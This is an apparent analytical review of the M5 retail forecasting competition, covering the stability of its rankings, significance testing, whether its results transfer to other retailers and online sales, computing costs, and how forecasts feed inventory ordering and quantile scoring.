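| Period | Im's skill relative to the bottom-up Lasso |
|---|---|
| February | 28% |
| March | 10% |
| April | 13% |
| Public | 4% |
| Private | 23% |

In the private period the Lasso scored 0.669, almost the same as ES_bu's 0.671, so it is a fair substitute for the organisers' best simple benchmark in the overall score. The official 22% improvement over ES_bu was therefore probably larger than Im's method would usually achieve. A retailer that adopted the method expecting a 22% improvement would have got less in three of the other four periods.

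The evidence for the middle-out model is weaker than the evidence against relying on one period. Ma and Fildes built it after the contest, when sales for all five periods were public. They note that it needs "the proper middle level" but report results only for level 9, so it is unclear whether a forecaster could have known in 2020 which level to choose.

Five periods are also too few to tell whether it is more accurate than Im's entry. Its average lead was 0.020, with a standard error of 0.023 because the lead varied so much between periods. If the average lead and the variation stayed the same and the periods were independent, it would take about 25 periods, or roughly two years of sales, for the lead to reach twice its standard error. All five of Ma and Fildes's periods fell between February and June 2016, so none included Thanksgiving or Christmas.

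## How far the final ranking can be trusted

YeonJun Im won M5 with a score of 0.520, against 0.528 for Matthias Anderer. Each aggregation level counts for one twelfth of the score, so an error larger by about 0.1 (12 × 0.008) at any one level would have erased Im's lead. For example, the two would have tied if Im's error on total sales had been 0.295 instead of 0.199, with all else equal. That would have been an ordinary error, since nine of the top 50 teams scored 0.295 or worse on total sales, and in the five-period test by Ma and Fildes a single model's score on total sales could move by more than 0.3 from one period to the next.

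Retraining the same model also changes its score slightly, because the training involves random choices. Before paying a prize, Makridakis and colleagues checked that a team's code reproduced its score to within 2%. Im beat Anderer by 1.5%, so a rerun of Im's code could have passed this check and still scored worse than Anderer's entry. But the rerun by Ma and Fildes came within 0.002 of Im's official score, so this randomness probably didn't decide first place. It could have decided the order of third, fourth and fifth place, because all three teams scored 0.536 after rounding.

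### What rank stability measures

A ranking with small margins can still be reliable, because a method that is slightly better every month will keep winning by a little. To test a ranking's reliability, a researcher has to repeat the contest on similar data and compare the two rankings. Hewamalage and colleagues did this with the top 50 M5 entries. They define rank stability as the average rank correlation between the rankings that the same evaluation procedure produces on comparable datasets, such as sales from other stores or from the same stores in other weeks.

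They use Spearman's rank correlation. For *n* teams, with *d* the difference between a team's two ranks, it is

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

As an example, the table compares the final order of the five prize winners with their order at level 12, ranked only against each other.

| Team | Final order | Order at level 12 | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Im | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Anderer | 2 | 5 | 9 |
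| Jeon and Seong | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Miyahara | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Lahoud | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The squared rank differences add up to 16, so the correlation is 1 − 96/120 = 0.2. The same calculation gives −0.5 between the orders at level 1 and level 12, so the winners with better forecasts of total sales tended to have worse forecasts of single products.

Swapping first and second place lowers Spearman's correlation as much as swapping 49th and 50th. With five teams, swapping the top two lowers it from 1 to 0.9, but with 50 teams the same swap barely changes it. Hewamalage and colleagues therefore report results for the top 5, 10, 20 and 50 separately.

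### Splitting the products and splitting the weeks

In their main experiment, Hewamalage and colleagues divided the 30,490 product-store series into two halves, ranked the teams on each half and correlated the two rankings. They repeated this for 76 different splits and averaged the results. All the measures in the table weight the 12 levels equally, as M5 did.

| Measure | Top 5 | Top 10 | Top 20 | Top 50 |
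|---|---|---|---|---|
| M5 score (WRMSSE) | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| RMSSE without dollar weights | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Absolute error with dollar weights | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| WAPE | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Symmetric percentage error | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.80 |

WAPE, the weighted absolute percentage error, is a series' total absolute error over the four weeks divided by its total sales. Despite its name, it has no dollar weights here. Apart from a similar measure that uses absolute instead of squared errors (0.31), the M5 score was by far the least stable measure for the prize winners. The order of the top five on half of the products would have been little help in predicting their order on the other half, even in the same stores and weeks.

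When Hewamalage and colleagues instead counted each series once, regardless of level, the scale-free measures reached stabilities of 0.96 to 1.00, but the totals had almost no influence.

A second experiment split the private test period into its first and last 14 days and ranked the top 50 in each half. With the M5 score, the correlation between the two rankings was −0.14. None of the other eight measures did much better, with correlations from −0.20 to 0.10. The correlation for WAPE, which had been very stable across products, was −0.07.

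The results for single levels show where the trouble lies. All figures are for the M5 score and the top 50.

| Level | Stability across products | Stability across time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Total | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| 2 State | 0.69 | 0.07 |
| 3 Store | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| 4 Category | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| 5 Department | 0.60 | −0.13 |
| 6 Category in each state | 0.63 | 0.03 |
| 7 Department in each state | 0.74 | 0.11 |
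| 8 Category in each store | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| 9 Department in each store | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| 10 Product | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| 11 Product in each state | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| 12 Product in each store | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| All levels | 0.56 | −0.14 |

At the three product levels, the ranking held up well, both on other products and in another two-week period. At the upper levels, it was moderately stable across products and close to random across time. When Hewamalage and colleagues also added up the days, reducing the contest to a single number for total sales over all 28 days, stability across products fell from 0.80 to 0.66.

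The combined score was less stable than the score at any single level. Hewamalage and colleagues attribute this to teams ranking differently at different levels. For example, if team A leads team B by 0.10 at the top level and trails by 0.08 at the bottom, A leads by 0.01 on average. If A's score at the top then gets worse by 0.03, B moves ahead overall, even though A still leads at the top and trails at the bottom. Because strengths and weaknesses cancel in the average, teams end up close together and a little luck can change their order.

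### Why 42,840 series are not enough

Luck on individual series averages out when there are many of them, provided that they have similar weights and that their errors are unrelated. M5 meets neither condition. The effect of unequal weights *w* can be expressed as an effective number of series:

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

This is the number of equally weighted series whose average would be as noisy as the weighted one, if all the series were equally noisy and had unrelated errors. It would be 42,840 if the M5 weighted every series equally, but with the actual weights it is at most 68. The grand total alone accounts for almost half of the sum in the denominator.

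Even 68 is too high, because every level contains the same sales on the same 28 days. *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish* (Sikder and Pillutla, 2026) examines six newer public rankings of general-purpose forecasting models and shows how much this matters. On one of them, BOOM, all nine neighbouring pairs in the top ten differ significantly if each of the 2,554 series counts as an independent source of evidence. Only five do, on the same scores, if all the series from one domain count as a single source, which leaves 23 sources. By the stricter count, M5 provides evidence from only one retailer and one period.

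### Multipliers, other measures and a lighter total

Hewamalage and colleagues also tested how easily multiplying each entry's forecasts by a single constant could change the ranking. For each entry, they tried 500 multipliers between 0 and 2 and kept the one that gave the lowest error on the actual sales. The adjusted ranking had a correlation of only 0.62 with the original on total sales, compared with 0.98 on product-store series. A constant can remove the average error over four weeks, which accounts for much of the difference between teams on total sales. On single products, daily noise dominates, so a constant can correct little of the error. This fits what happened to the magic numbers that participants tuned on the public leaderboard.

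The choice of measure also affected the order of the top 50, although some parts of it mattered more than others:

| Measure | Rank correlation with the official M5 order |
|---|---|
| Scaled absolute error with dollar weights | 0.93 |
| RMSSE without dollar weights | 0.73 |
| WAPE | 0.54 |
| Absolute error with dollar weights, unscaled | 0.50 |

Using absolute instead of squared errors made little difference to the ranking as long as the scaling and weights stayed the same, but changing either of those made a large difference. Hewamalage and colleagues caution that the correlations behind these findings are less reliable when the measures are unstable.

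They found a partial remedy in a simplified score that used only the top and bottom levels. As they raised the weight of the total from zero, stability fell slowly at first, staying close to its best value up to a weight of about 0.05 for the top 50, or 0.18 for the top 10. It then dropped, and recovered somewhat when the total had nearly all the weight. Future organisers could therefore give totals a real influence on the ranking without making them decisive. The experiment tested stability only across products, so it does not show that the lighter weight would also help from month to month.

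Some leaderboards are less sensitive to their weights. The ranking in *fev-bench* (2025), a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks, stayed almost the same when its creators balanced the tasks by domain or by frequency. Yet Sikder and Pillutla could not separate any two neighbours in the top ten of its leaderboard in November 2026. Reweighting old results tests one decision by the organisers, but it cannot show how the models would rank on new data.

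### Weaknesses of the stability study

The second fortnight is also further ahead, so comparing the two fortnights mixes the effect of a longer horizon with that of a different period. Some methods may forecast well one week ahead but poorly four weeks ahead, in which case their fall in the ranking would be repeatable. Hewamalage and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that the difference in horizon matters less than it seems, since the order at level 12 held despite it. Their argument is only partly convincing, because the errors that build up in a recursive model can affect many products at once and so harm the totals more than the ranking at level 12.

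There was also only one pair of fortnights to compare. The correlation between two unrelated rankings of 50 teams varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√49, or 0.14, so chance would often produce a value like the reported −0.14. That value does rule out strong agreement between the two halves, but it is too weak to support Hewamalage and colleagues' conclusion that the better a method was in the first half, the worse it was in the second.

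Choosing the teams by their final result probably lowered the correlations further. The top 50 had the best scores over all products and all 28 days, so a team that did badly in one half had to do well in the other to be included. Two dice are independent, for example, but among the six throws that total at least 10, the correlation between them is −0.5. Hewamalage and colleagues note that this way of choosing teams is imperfect, but not that it lowers the correlations. The effect should be strongest for the M5 score itself, because it was used to select the teams, so part of WAPE's advantage may come from the selection.

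A ranking based on half of the products is also noisier than one based on all of them. Psychologists use the Spearman–Brown formula to predict the reliability of a full test from that of its halves. If the formula carries over to M5, stability for full-sized datasets would be about 0.72 instead of 0.56 for the top 50, and 0.45 instead of 0.29 for the top five. The order of the prize winners would still be largely unpredictable, and these estimates don't account for any change over time.

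Another possible explanation, though at most a partial one, is that the leading methods were too similar to rank. Most of the teams that described their methods used LightGBM with much the same features. The teams in 22nd and 23rd place have identical scores at all 12 levels, and those in 35th and 37th place never differ by more than 0.004. No measure could rank such pairs reliably. But similarity alone can't explain why the order was most stable at the levels where the scores were closest together. On product-store series, where the best and worst of the 50 teams differed by about 4%, stability across products was 0.93.

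A stable measure can also be useless. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that ranking the methods alphabetically would give perfect stability. The symmetric percentage error has a similar problem at level 12, where its stability rounds to 1.00 even though every team would minimise it by multiplying its forecasts by zero. WAPE and the dollar-weighted absolute error, which Hewamalage and colleagues consider a reasonable alternative to the M5 score, share some of this fault because both are also based on absolute errors. The instability of the M5 score is a reason to test it on more weeks, but not necessarily to replace it with WAPE.

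### What a significance test on one period can show

According to *Beyond Point Forecasts* (2026), a survey of forecasting research, the Diebold–Mariano test is the standard way to compare two methods. It divides the average difference between their forecast errors by the standard error of that average. Like the test the M5 organisers applied to average ranks, it can detect smaller differences as the number of forecast errors grows.

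Islam and Mohammed (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, show on monthly M5 data how much depends on the number of errors tested. They compared seven simple methods, one of which repeated last year's sales with an adjustment for recent growth. On total sales, with 120 errors per method, this method ranked first and none of the other six was significantly better. On product-store series, with about 1.4 million errors, it ranked last and the other six were all significantly better. The reversal is probably real, but with 1.4 million errors even a trivial difference would be statistically significant.

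A test over series also treats the period as fixed. Suppose that the difference between two methods on series *i* has three parts: a lasting difference *δ*, an effect *u* of that particular month that hits all series alike, and noise specific to the series. If *u* has variance *τ*² and the noise has variance *s*², the average difference over *N* series has the variance

$$\tau^2+\frac{s^2}{N}$$

Adding more series shrinks the second term but not the first. A test over series cannot estimate *τ* from only one period, and in effect sets it to zero.

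For instance, suppose two methods are equally good in the long run, with *s* = 0.3, *τ* = 0.02 and *N* = 42,840. The test's standard error is then 0.3/√42,840 = 0.0014, so any average difference above about 0.003 counts as significant. Monthly luck alone will produce a larger difference than this about 89% of the time. Such a result would correctly show that one method was better on these products in these four weeks, but it would be no evidence about which one to use in July.

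A researcher could test the 28 daily differences instead. This would take some shared shocks into account, but 28 neighbouring days in May and June can't show how two methods compare in December. *Comparing Forecasting Performance with Panel Data* (Qu, Timmermann and Zhu, 2023) develops tests that use variation across both units and periods, and applies them to growth and inflation forecasts for many countries. Islam and Mohammed ran a simpler check on their own company's sales data. They averaged the differences between methods within each calendar month and tested the 25 monthly averages. All 19 methods that had beaten the company's forecast still did so. Large differences can therefore survive a proper test, but such a test requires data from many periods.

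Sikder and Pillutla measure the power of a leaderboard by its resolution, the smallest true difference that a test would detect 80% of the time. In large samples this is about 2.8 standard errors. The scores of Im and Miyahara on Ma and Fildes's five periods allow a rough estimate for M5. The gap between the two methods' scores had a standard deviation of 0.019 across periods, so a single period has a resolution of about 0.053, nearly as large as the 0.056 range of the entire top 50. If the gap between Im and Anderer varied as much and Im's true lead were 0.008, detecting that lead 80% of the time would take about 44 periods, or more than three years of sales. This estimate is uncertain because it rests on only five periods, and the gap varies more between less similar methods. For Ma and Fildes's recursive and direct models, its standard deviation was 0.14.

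### Which conclusions hold

The exact places in the final ranking are not reliable. If we take twice the standard deviation of 0.019 as a rough limit, Im's lead is hard to attribute to luck only when compared with teams from around 22nd place down. Sikder and Pillutla recommend that leaderboards show such a leading group, or tier, instead of a strict order. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) proposes giving each model a range of plausible ranks and a predicted range for a new task. The M5 organisers could have published ranges of plausible ranks for the products they had, but predicting ranges for new weeks would have required more than one test period.

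The leading group's advantage over simple methods is much more certain. The 50th team beat the ES_bu benchmark by 0.095, more than the gap between first and 50th place. Hewamalage and colleagues likewise expect broad conclusions, such as the effectiveness of decision trees, to hold. Their experiments don't test this, since they only reordered 50 leading entries that mostly belonged to the same family. Im's lead over a simple regression benchmark held in all five of Ma and Fildes's periods, which is better evidence.

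The ranking for single products is also fairly dependable, at least within these stores and weeks. A retailer could expect a team that did well at level 12 to do well on other products too, although the top 50 teams had similar scores at that level.

The ranking is weakest as evidence that a particular technique works. Anderer, who corrected the overall sales level, finished only 0.008 ahead of Miyahara, who did not, and a gap that small could easily be luck.

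## Whether the results carry over to other retailers and years

The M5 sales data came from ten stores of one American retailer and ended in June 2016. To test how far the results apply elsewhere, researchers have compared the sales records of different retailers and run M5-style methods on other retailers' data. Most kinds of sales pattern found elsewhere also occur in M5, and boosted trees usually beat simple methods at other store chains. But on sales data from online retailers, the ranking of the methods changed completely.

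### How similar the sales records are

Theodorou and colleagues compared the M5 product-store series with records from two other grocery retailers. The records from Corporación Favorita contain 174,654 series from 54 stores in Ecuador and cover 2013 to 2017. Those from a Greek supermarket chain contain 7,248 series and cover April 2018 to May 2020.

They described each series with numerical features, such as the share of days without sales, the strength of the trend and the irregularity of the pattern. They started with 836 features, calculated each for daily, weekly and monthly sales, and discarded those that were missing, uninformative or nearly duplicates of others, which left 42. They then used a technique called t-SNE to place each series on a flat map based on these 42 features, with similar series close together. They laid a grid of 900 squares over the map and looked for squares where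 one retailer had a series and another had none.

| Retailer | Compared with | Squares that only the first retailer fills | Share of the first retailer's series in those squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favorita | M5 | 5.56% | 2.48% |
| Greek chain | M5 | 0.67% | 0.37% |
| M5 | Favorita | 0.11% | 0.02% |
| M5 | Greek chain | 18.78% | 14.70% |

Very few of the other retailers' series fell in regions where M5 had no series. Theodorou and colleagues conclude that the datasets differ only slightly and that the M5 findings can be relevant to various retailers.

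However, a single series can fill a square. If all slow products fell in one square and all fast ones in another, a retailer with 99 slow products and one fast one would appear to match a retailer with one slow product and 99 fast ones. M5 has about 34 series per square on average, so one unusual Walmart product can stand for hundreds of ordinary products at Favorita.

The mix of series is in fact very different:

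| Type of series | M5 | Favorita | Greek chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermittent (long gaps, steady quantities) | 73.35% | 25.37% | 29.57% |
| Lumpy (long gaps, varying quantities) | 17.01% | 30.91% | 41.75% |
| Smooth (frequent sales, steady quantities) | 6.76% | 23.07% | 10.58% |
| Erratic (frequent sales, varying quantities) | 2.88% | 20.65% | 18.10% |

About 48% of the M5 series would have to change type to match the mix in Favorita, and 44% to match the Greek chain. Some of the difference from the Greek chain may arise because its series record sales for warehouses rather than single stores.

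Therefore, a retailer can probably find M5 series that resemble its own and check which methods did best on them, as Theodorou and colleagues suggest. But it can't assume that the overall M5 ranking applies to its own mix of products. The study covered only grocers with physical stores, compared no forecasts, and left out prices and promotions.

### Walmart's steady prices

Kolassa objects that Walmart's steady prices, which helped exponential smoothing in M5, are not typical of retailers. Most retailers rely on promotions, whose effects vary widely. For one product at a European store, sales were not highest during the promotions with the largest price cuts. Promotions also make demand more variable, and customers are especially annoyed when a promoted product is out of stock. Kolassa expects more complex methods to beat exponential smoothing more clearly on data with many promotions than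 they did in M5.

Iyer and Dabbeeru (2026), in *Forecasting Retail Sales at Every Grain*, measured how much LightGBM depends on prices and promotions at four retailers. Besides M5, they used ten Favorita stores, six product categories from Dominick's (a Chicago supermarket chain) in the 1990s, and 55 breakfast products in 77 stores from 2009 to 2012. They trained LightGBM with each retailer's plan (the prices, promotions and events recorded in its data), then hid the plan for the forecast weeks, as if the retailer had planned nothing.

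For single products in single stores, hiding the plan raised the error by only 0.7% on M5. It raised the error by 6% on Favorita, by 11 to 41% in the Dominick's categories and by 41% on the breakfast products. These figures probably overstate the value of the plan, because a model trained without it would have learned to rely more on other information. But that is true for all four retailers, so M5 still differs from the other three. Kolassa is right that M5 barely tested how well a method predicts the effect of a price cut.

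### Boosted trees at other store chains

Earlier Kaggle contests partly fit Kolassa's expectation. According to Bojer and Meldgaard, statistical methods won the two earlier Walmart contests, in 2014 and 2015. In those contests, the better of two naive benchmarks had an error 36 to 42% higher than the winner's. Boosted trees won the 2015 contest for the drugstore chain Rossmann, and a combination of boosted trees and neural networks won Favorita's in 2018. In the Rossmann and Favorita contests, the benchmark's error was more than twice the winner's. But the contests used different error measures, and boosted-tree software improved during these years, so the larger margins may have little to do with promotions.

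Iyer and Dabbeeru scored every dataset with the M5 measure, so their results can be compared more directly. Their benchmark was exponential smoothing fitted at every level, then reconciled so that the forecasts added up. They tried several ways of reconciling, and the table shows the best one for each dataset.

| Dataset | Rise in LightGBM's product-store error without the plan | LightGBM, all levels | Exponential smoothing, all levels | LightGBM's skill |
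|---|---|---|---|---|
| M5 | 0.7% | 0.697 | 0.945 | 26% |
| Favorita | 6% | 0.448 | 0.570 | 21% |
| Breakfast products | 41% | 0.494 | 0.693 | 29% |
| Dominick's: analgesics | 11% | 0.702 | 0.836 | 16% |
| Dominick's: bottled juice | 16% | 0.581 | 0.878 | 34% |
| Dominick's: cheese | 26% | 0.532 | 0.742 | 28% |
| Dominick's: frozen entrees | 41% | 0.338 | 0.549 | 38% |
| Dominick's: soft drinks | 34% | 0.680 | 0.617 | −10% |
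| Dominick's: snack crackers | 21% | 0.778 | 0.698 | −11% |

LightGBM beat exponential smoothing on seven of the nine datasets, usually by a margin similar to the M5 winner's 22%. This is good evidence that its success in M5 was not specific to Walmart.

The results only weakly support the idea that promotions increase LightGBM's advantage. The rank correlation between dependence on the plan and skill is 0.32, but nine datasets are too few for a firm conclusion. LightGBM even lost on soft drinks, the most heavily promoted of Dominick's 28 categories, where customers bought 55% of units on a deal. Iyer and Dabbeeru explain that exponential smoothing was more accurate there at the higher levels, which account for most of the score. Ma and Fildes found a similar weakness in summed product forecasts in their tests on M5.

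Several details of the comparison affect the margins. Choosing the best reconciliation afterwards favours exponential smoothing, but the exponential smoothing used for single products in single stores had no weekly pattern, unlike the organisers' ES_bu, which makes it a weaker benchmark on daily data. Iyer and Dabbeeru picked four of the six Dominick's categories because a neural network they were developing had trailed LightGBM badly there, so these categories may suit LightGBM unusually well.

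*Comparative Analysis of Modern Machine Learning Models for Retail Sales Forecasting* (2025) reports similar results for another chain with physical stores. LightGBM and XGBoost, a similar program, beat neural networks in most of its tests. When the researchers added a broader range of products, the two programs stayed about as accurate, while the neural networks got worse.

### What a retailer can take over from M5

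Model settings seem to transfer well between retailers. On Favorita, LightGBM scored 0.450 with the settings Iyer and Dabbeeru had tuned on M5, and 0.448 with settings tuned on Favorita itself. Tuning mattered, cutting the error from 0.922 to 0.580 on the earlier Favorita weeks used to choose the settings. However, they tested only this transfer, and they still advise retailers to tune on their own data.

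Training LightGBM on M5 and Favorita together raised its error on M5 from 0.697 to 0.851 and on Favorita from 0.448 to 0.459. Global models gain from learning across one retailer's products, but combining these two retailers' data did not help.

Retailers also keep adding and dropping products. M5 hardly tested how well models handle this, since even its newest products had about three months of sales history. Iyer and Dabbeeru therefore trained LightGBM on four fifths of the products and used it to forecast the remaining fifth, giving it those products' recent sales as input.

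| Dataset | Rise in error on the omitted products | Forecast as a share of actual sales | Rise in error without product labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| M5 | 0.083 | 84% | 0.009 |
| Favorita | 0.171 | 77% | 0.043 |
| Breakfast products | 0.311 | 66% | 0.061 |

Most of the loss in accuracy came from the product label, a feature that identifies the product being forecast. The training data didn't include the labels of the omitted products, and the model's forecasts for them were far too low. Removing the label solved most of this problem but made forecasts slightly worse for products in the training data. A retailer with a fast-changing range may therefore prefer a model that would score worse in a contest like M5. These tests used products that already had some sales, so they don't show how well LightGBM would forecast sales of a completely new product.

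### A different ranking for online retailers

Zanotti (2025), in *The cost of ensembling*, ran eight global methods on data from both M5 and VN1, a 2024 forecasting contest. The VN1 data cover weekly sales of 15,053 products by 46 online retailers, mostly in the United States, from 2020 to 2024. Zanotti forecast only single products and tested each method over a full year. The table gives the average RMSSE, with ranks in brackets. Zanotti scaled the errors on daily data by the change from the same day a week earlier, which the M5 competition did not do, so only the ranks are comparable between the two datasets.

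| Method | Type | M5 | VN1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | Boosted trees | 0.739 (1) | 1.898 (4) |
| LightGBM | Boosted trees | 0.755 (2) | 3.540 (6) |
| Linear regression | Linear | 0.760 (3) | 6.535 (8) |
| NBEATSx | Neural network | 0.799 (4) | 1.704 (2) |
| Multilayer perceptron | Neural network | 0.804 (5) | 1.554 (1) |
| NHITS | Neural network | 0.812 (6) | 1.705 (3) |
| TCN | Neural network | 0.847 (7) | 1.960 (5) |
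| CatBoost | Boosted trees | 0.926 (8) | 5.355 (7) |

The rank correlation between these methods' rankings on M5 and VN1 is exactly zero, so the M5 ranking would not have helped anyone choose among them for VN1.

Boosted trees may still be suitable for online sales. For M5, Zanotti could copy settings from leading entries and use information about special events, but much of this was unavailable for VN1. XGBoost and LightGBM work similarly, yet LightGBM's error on VN1 was almost twice as large, which suggests that poor settings explain part of its low rank. VN1 also used weekly forecasts that reached 13 weeks ahead, while M5's reached 28 days. Still, a retailer that adopts LightGBM because of M5 and doesn't tune it carefully could get a similarly poor result.

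### Other seasons, later years and the pandemic

Iyer and Dabbeeru ran their main M5 tests on four periods from November 2015 to February 2016. Unlike the official M5 periods and those of Ma and Fildes, these included Thanksgiving and Christmas. LightGBM's average score was 0.697 in these periods, compared with 0.618 in three periods from the end of February to May. A retailer's errors in winter are therefore likely to be larger than the official M5 scores suggest.

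It is harder to tell whether the results carry over to the pandemic. The Greek data include the first lockdown, and Theodorou and colleagues conclude that the period examined does not affect how well M5 covers other data. But their features summarise each series over its whole history, about two years on average, and the lockdown came only at the end. A sudden change that ruins forecasts for several weeks may hardly alter those features.

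The VN1 data begin in 2020, so the methods were trained on sales during the pandemic and did not have to forecast its arrival. Zanotti also averaged the forecasts of several methods and tested how quickly these averages became outdated. Even with no retraining for a year, their errors on single products rose by less than 2% on M5 and less than 3% on VN1. Zanotti attributes this to the stability of both datasets. The result shows that models can stay nearly as accurate for a year when sales are stable, but not that a model trained in early 2020 would have stayed accurate during the lockdowns that followed.

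### Scale and computing cost at Walmart

Seaman and Bowman (2022), forecasters at Walmart, write in *Applicability of the M5 to Forecasting at Walmart* that M5 closely parallels the difficulties of forecasting in industry and that many interesting ideas came from its results. This supports the view that the task was realistic, but it could still be far smaller than the forecasting task retailers face in practice.

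Petropoulos and colleagues report that Walmart sells about 200,000 products and has more than 10,000 stores, which makes two billion product-store combinations, about 66,000 times the number of product-store series in M5. Wellens and colleagues report that Walmart needs over a billion forecasts a day in the United States alone.

Wellens and colleagues estimated the cost of a method like YeonJun Im's for a retailer with 1,000 stores, each selling 100,000 products. Retraining every two weeks would mean training about 5.2 million models a year. If each model took ten minutes on a rented 32-processor machine, the training would cost $685,956 a year, or about $686 per store. The estimate leaves out the cost of developing the models and producing the forecasts.

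A simpler version could cost the same retailer much less, about $26,000 a year at the rate Petropoulos and colleagues calculated for their partial copy of Im's method. Computing cost is therefore hardly a reason for a large chain to rule out boosted trees, though it is a reason to choose the method carefully. Whether greater accuracy is worth even this cost depends on how much it improves stock decisions.

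Wellens and colleagues also tested transfer learning, which reuses parts of one trained model in another. They applied it to Im's ten recursive models for single stores:

1. They trained one model for each of the three states, using a random sample of the state's data about as large as the data for one store.
2. They copied each state's model to all of its stores.
3. They kept the yes-or-no questions in every decision tree but recalculated the predictions at the ends of the branches from the store's last year of sales.

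This took 23 to 26% less time than training ten separate models, because finding good questions is the slowest part of building a tree. Accuracy was about the same overall, but slightly better for totals and slightly worse for detailed forecasts. Skipping the third step saved about 70% of the time but made the forecasts about 5% less accurate. A 25% saving would be worth $171,489 a year to the retailer in the cost example.

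Retraining less often can save more computing time, and it needs no new code. In Zanotti's tests on M5, retraining the averaged methods every two weeks instead of every week cut computing time by about a third, with almost no change in accuracy on single products. With weekly retraining, XGBoost took 4.3 hours of computing for the test year and was slightly more accurate than LightGBM, which took 12.3 hours. Averaging the two took 16.6 hours and was no more accurate than XGBoost alone.

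## Whether a more accurate forecast leads to better stock decisions

A retailer can justify a more expensive forecasting method only if it reduces unsold stock or empty shelves. M5 measured neither, but researchers and software firms have since used its data to simulate store orders. In these simulations, much better forecasts usually lowered costs. Small differences in accuracy, like those between the leading M5 teams, often had no effect on costs, and sometimes the more accurate method raised them.

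### How a store turns a forecast into an order

A common rule for ordering stock is the order-up-to policy. As *Business Metric-Aware Forecasting for Inventory Management* (2023) defines it, a store orders enough every *T* days to bring its stock up to a level *S*. The forecast determines *S*.

Suppose a store orders once a week and deliveries take three days. After each order, the store's stock, including goods on the way, must last ten days, until next week's order arrives. If customers want an average of one unit a day, mean demand over those ten days is 10 units. The table shows what happens at different stock levels if purchases are independent and random (a Poisson distribution).

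| Units available for the ten days | Chance that demand exceeds them | Average lost sales | Average units left over | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42% | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.50 |
| 13 | 14% | 0.32 | 3.32 | 0.99 |
| 15 | 5% | 0.10 | 5.10 | 1.12 |
| 17 | 1% | 0.03 | 7.03 | 1.43 |

The last column gives the cost at 1.0 per lost sale and 0.2 per unit left over. These rates come from VN2, a later contest in which participants submitted weekly orders instead of forecasts. *One Global Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), the winner's report, describes the rules.

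If this store stocked only the mean, it would therefore run short in four periods out of ten, even with a perfect forecast of that mean. The store needs a high quantile of demand, such as the 95% quantile, which is the quantity that demand stays within 95% of the time. Here that is 15 units, and the 5 units above the mean are the safety stock. Spiliotis, Makridakis and colleagues, in *Product sales probabilistic forecasting*, also stress that setting safety stock requires estimating the upper part of the sales distribution.

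The costs determine which quantile is best. One more unit saves the cost of a lost sale, *b*, if demand exceeds the current stock, and otherwise adds the holding cost, *h*. The store should keep adding units until the probability of meeting all demand reaches

$$\frac{b}{b+h}$$

With the VN2 costs, this is 1/1.2, or 83%, so the store should stock 13 units. This trade-off is known as the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must decide each morning how many papers to buy.

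### The Uncertainty track and the pinball loss

In M5's second track, teams forecast nine quantiles of sales for each series and day: 0.5, 2.5, 16.5, 25, 50, 75, 83.5, 97.5 and 99.5%. In *The M5 uncertainty competition*, Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues (2021) consider these nine enough to describe the whole distribution of future sales.

The score used the pinball loss. For sales *y* and a forecast *q* of the quantile *τ*, it is

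$$L_\tau(y,q)=\tau\max(y-q,\,0)+(1-\tau)\max(q-y,\,0)$$

If a team forecasts 6 units as the 97.5% quantile, sales of 9 give a loss of 0.975 × 3 = 2.925, while sales of 3 give a loss of 0.025 × 3 = 0.075. Forecasting the true quantile minimises the average loss. As in the Accuracy track, the organisers scaled the losses, weighted them by dollar sales and gave the 12 levels equal weight.

In the newsvendor problem, each lost sale costs *b* and each leftover unit costs *h*. The total cost is exactly *b* + *h* times the pinball loss at the quantile *τ* = *b*/(*b* + *h*). A lower pinball loss at this quantile therefore means a lower cost, while a lower squared error, the measure used in the Accuracy track, does not necessarily mean a lower cost.

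Even so, the Uncertainty score was only loosely tied to stock costs, because it averaged the losses at all nine quantiles. For the team in sixth place, the loss was 0.332 at the median, 0.061 at the 97.5% quantile and 0.017 at the 99.5% quantile. Stores that aim to be almost always in stock depend on the two highest quantiles, but these made up only 5% of this team's score. A team could therefore forecast them badly with little effect on its result.

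The forecasts were also for single days, and daily quantiles can't be added together to get the quantile for a longer period. In the example above, the 97.5% quantile of demand is 3 units for one day, but for the ten-day total it is 17 rather than 30, because ten unusually busy days in a row are extremely unlikely.

### Quantiles taken straight from past sales

Kolassa tested how well very simple quantile forecasts would have done. One method took each quantile directly from a product's entire sales history, and another did so separately for each weekday. For single products in single stores (level 12), their losses were 0.312 and 0.310, which Kolassa judges competitive with the top 50 teams at this level. None of the four theoretical distributions he also fitted did better.

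A team at Lokad, a company that sells supply chain software, had the best score at level 12. Its score of 0.264 was about 15% lower than the weekday method's, so "competitive" is generous when the comparison is with the best entry. The simple methods did much worse at the top level, total sales, where the weekday method's loss was 0.507, compared with 0.081 for Lokad's team.

*A white-boxed ISSM approach to estimate uncertainty distributions of Walmart sales* (de Rezende, Egert and colleagues, 2021) describes the Lokad team's method, which used no machine learning. The team used a form of exponential smoothing to track how much each product was selling in a given store, then multiplied that level by calendar factors calculated for the product's department in that store. A negative binomial distribution, which allows more variation than the Poisson, then gave the probability of each possible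 number of sales. From these probabilities, the team simulated 10,000 possible sales paths per product. A store could total each path over ten days and take the quantile it needs from those totals, which avoids the problem of adding daily quantiles.

At level 12, this method beat the organisers' exponential smoothing benchmark by 12%. In the Accuracy track, the best team at that level beat ES_bu by only about 4%. Better methods may help more with quantiles than with averages, although the quantile benchmark was also weaker. Kolassa points out that the organisers' quantile benchmarks assumed a normal distribution, which can produce fractional or negative quantiles for products that sell in ones and twos.

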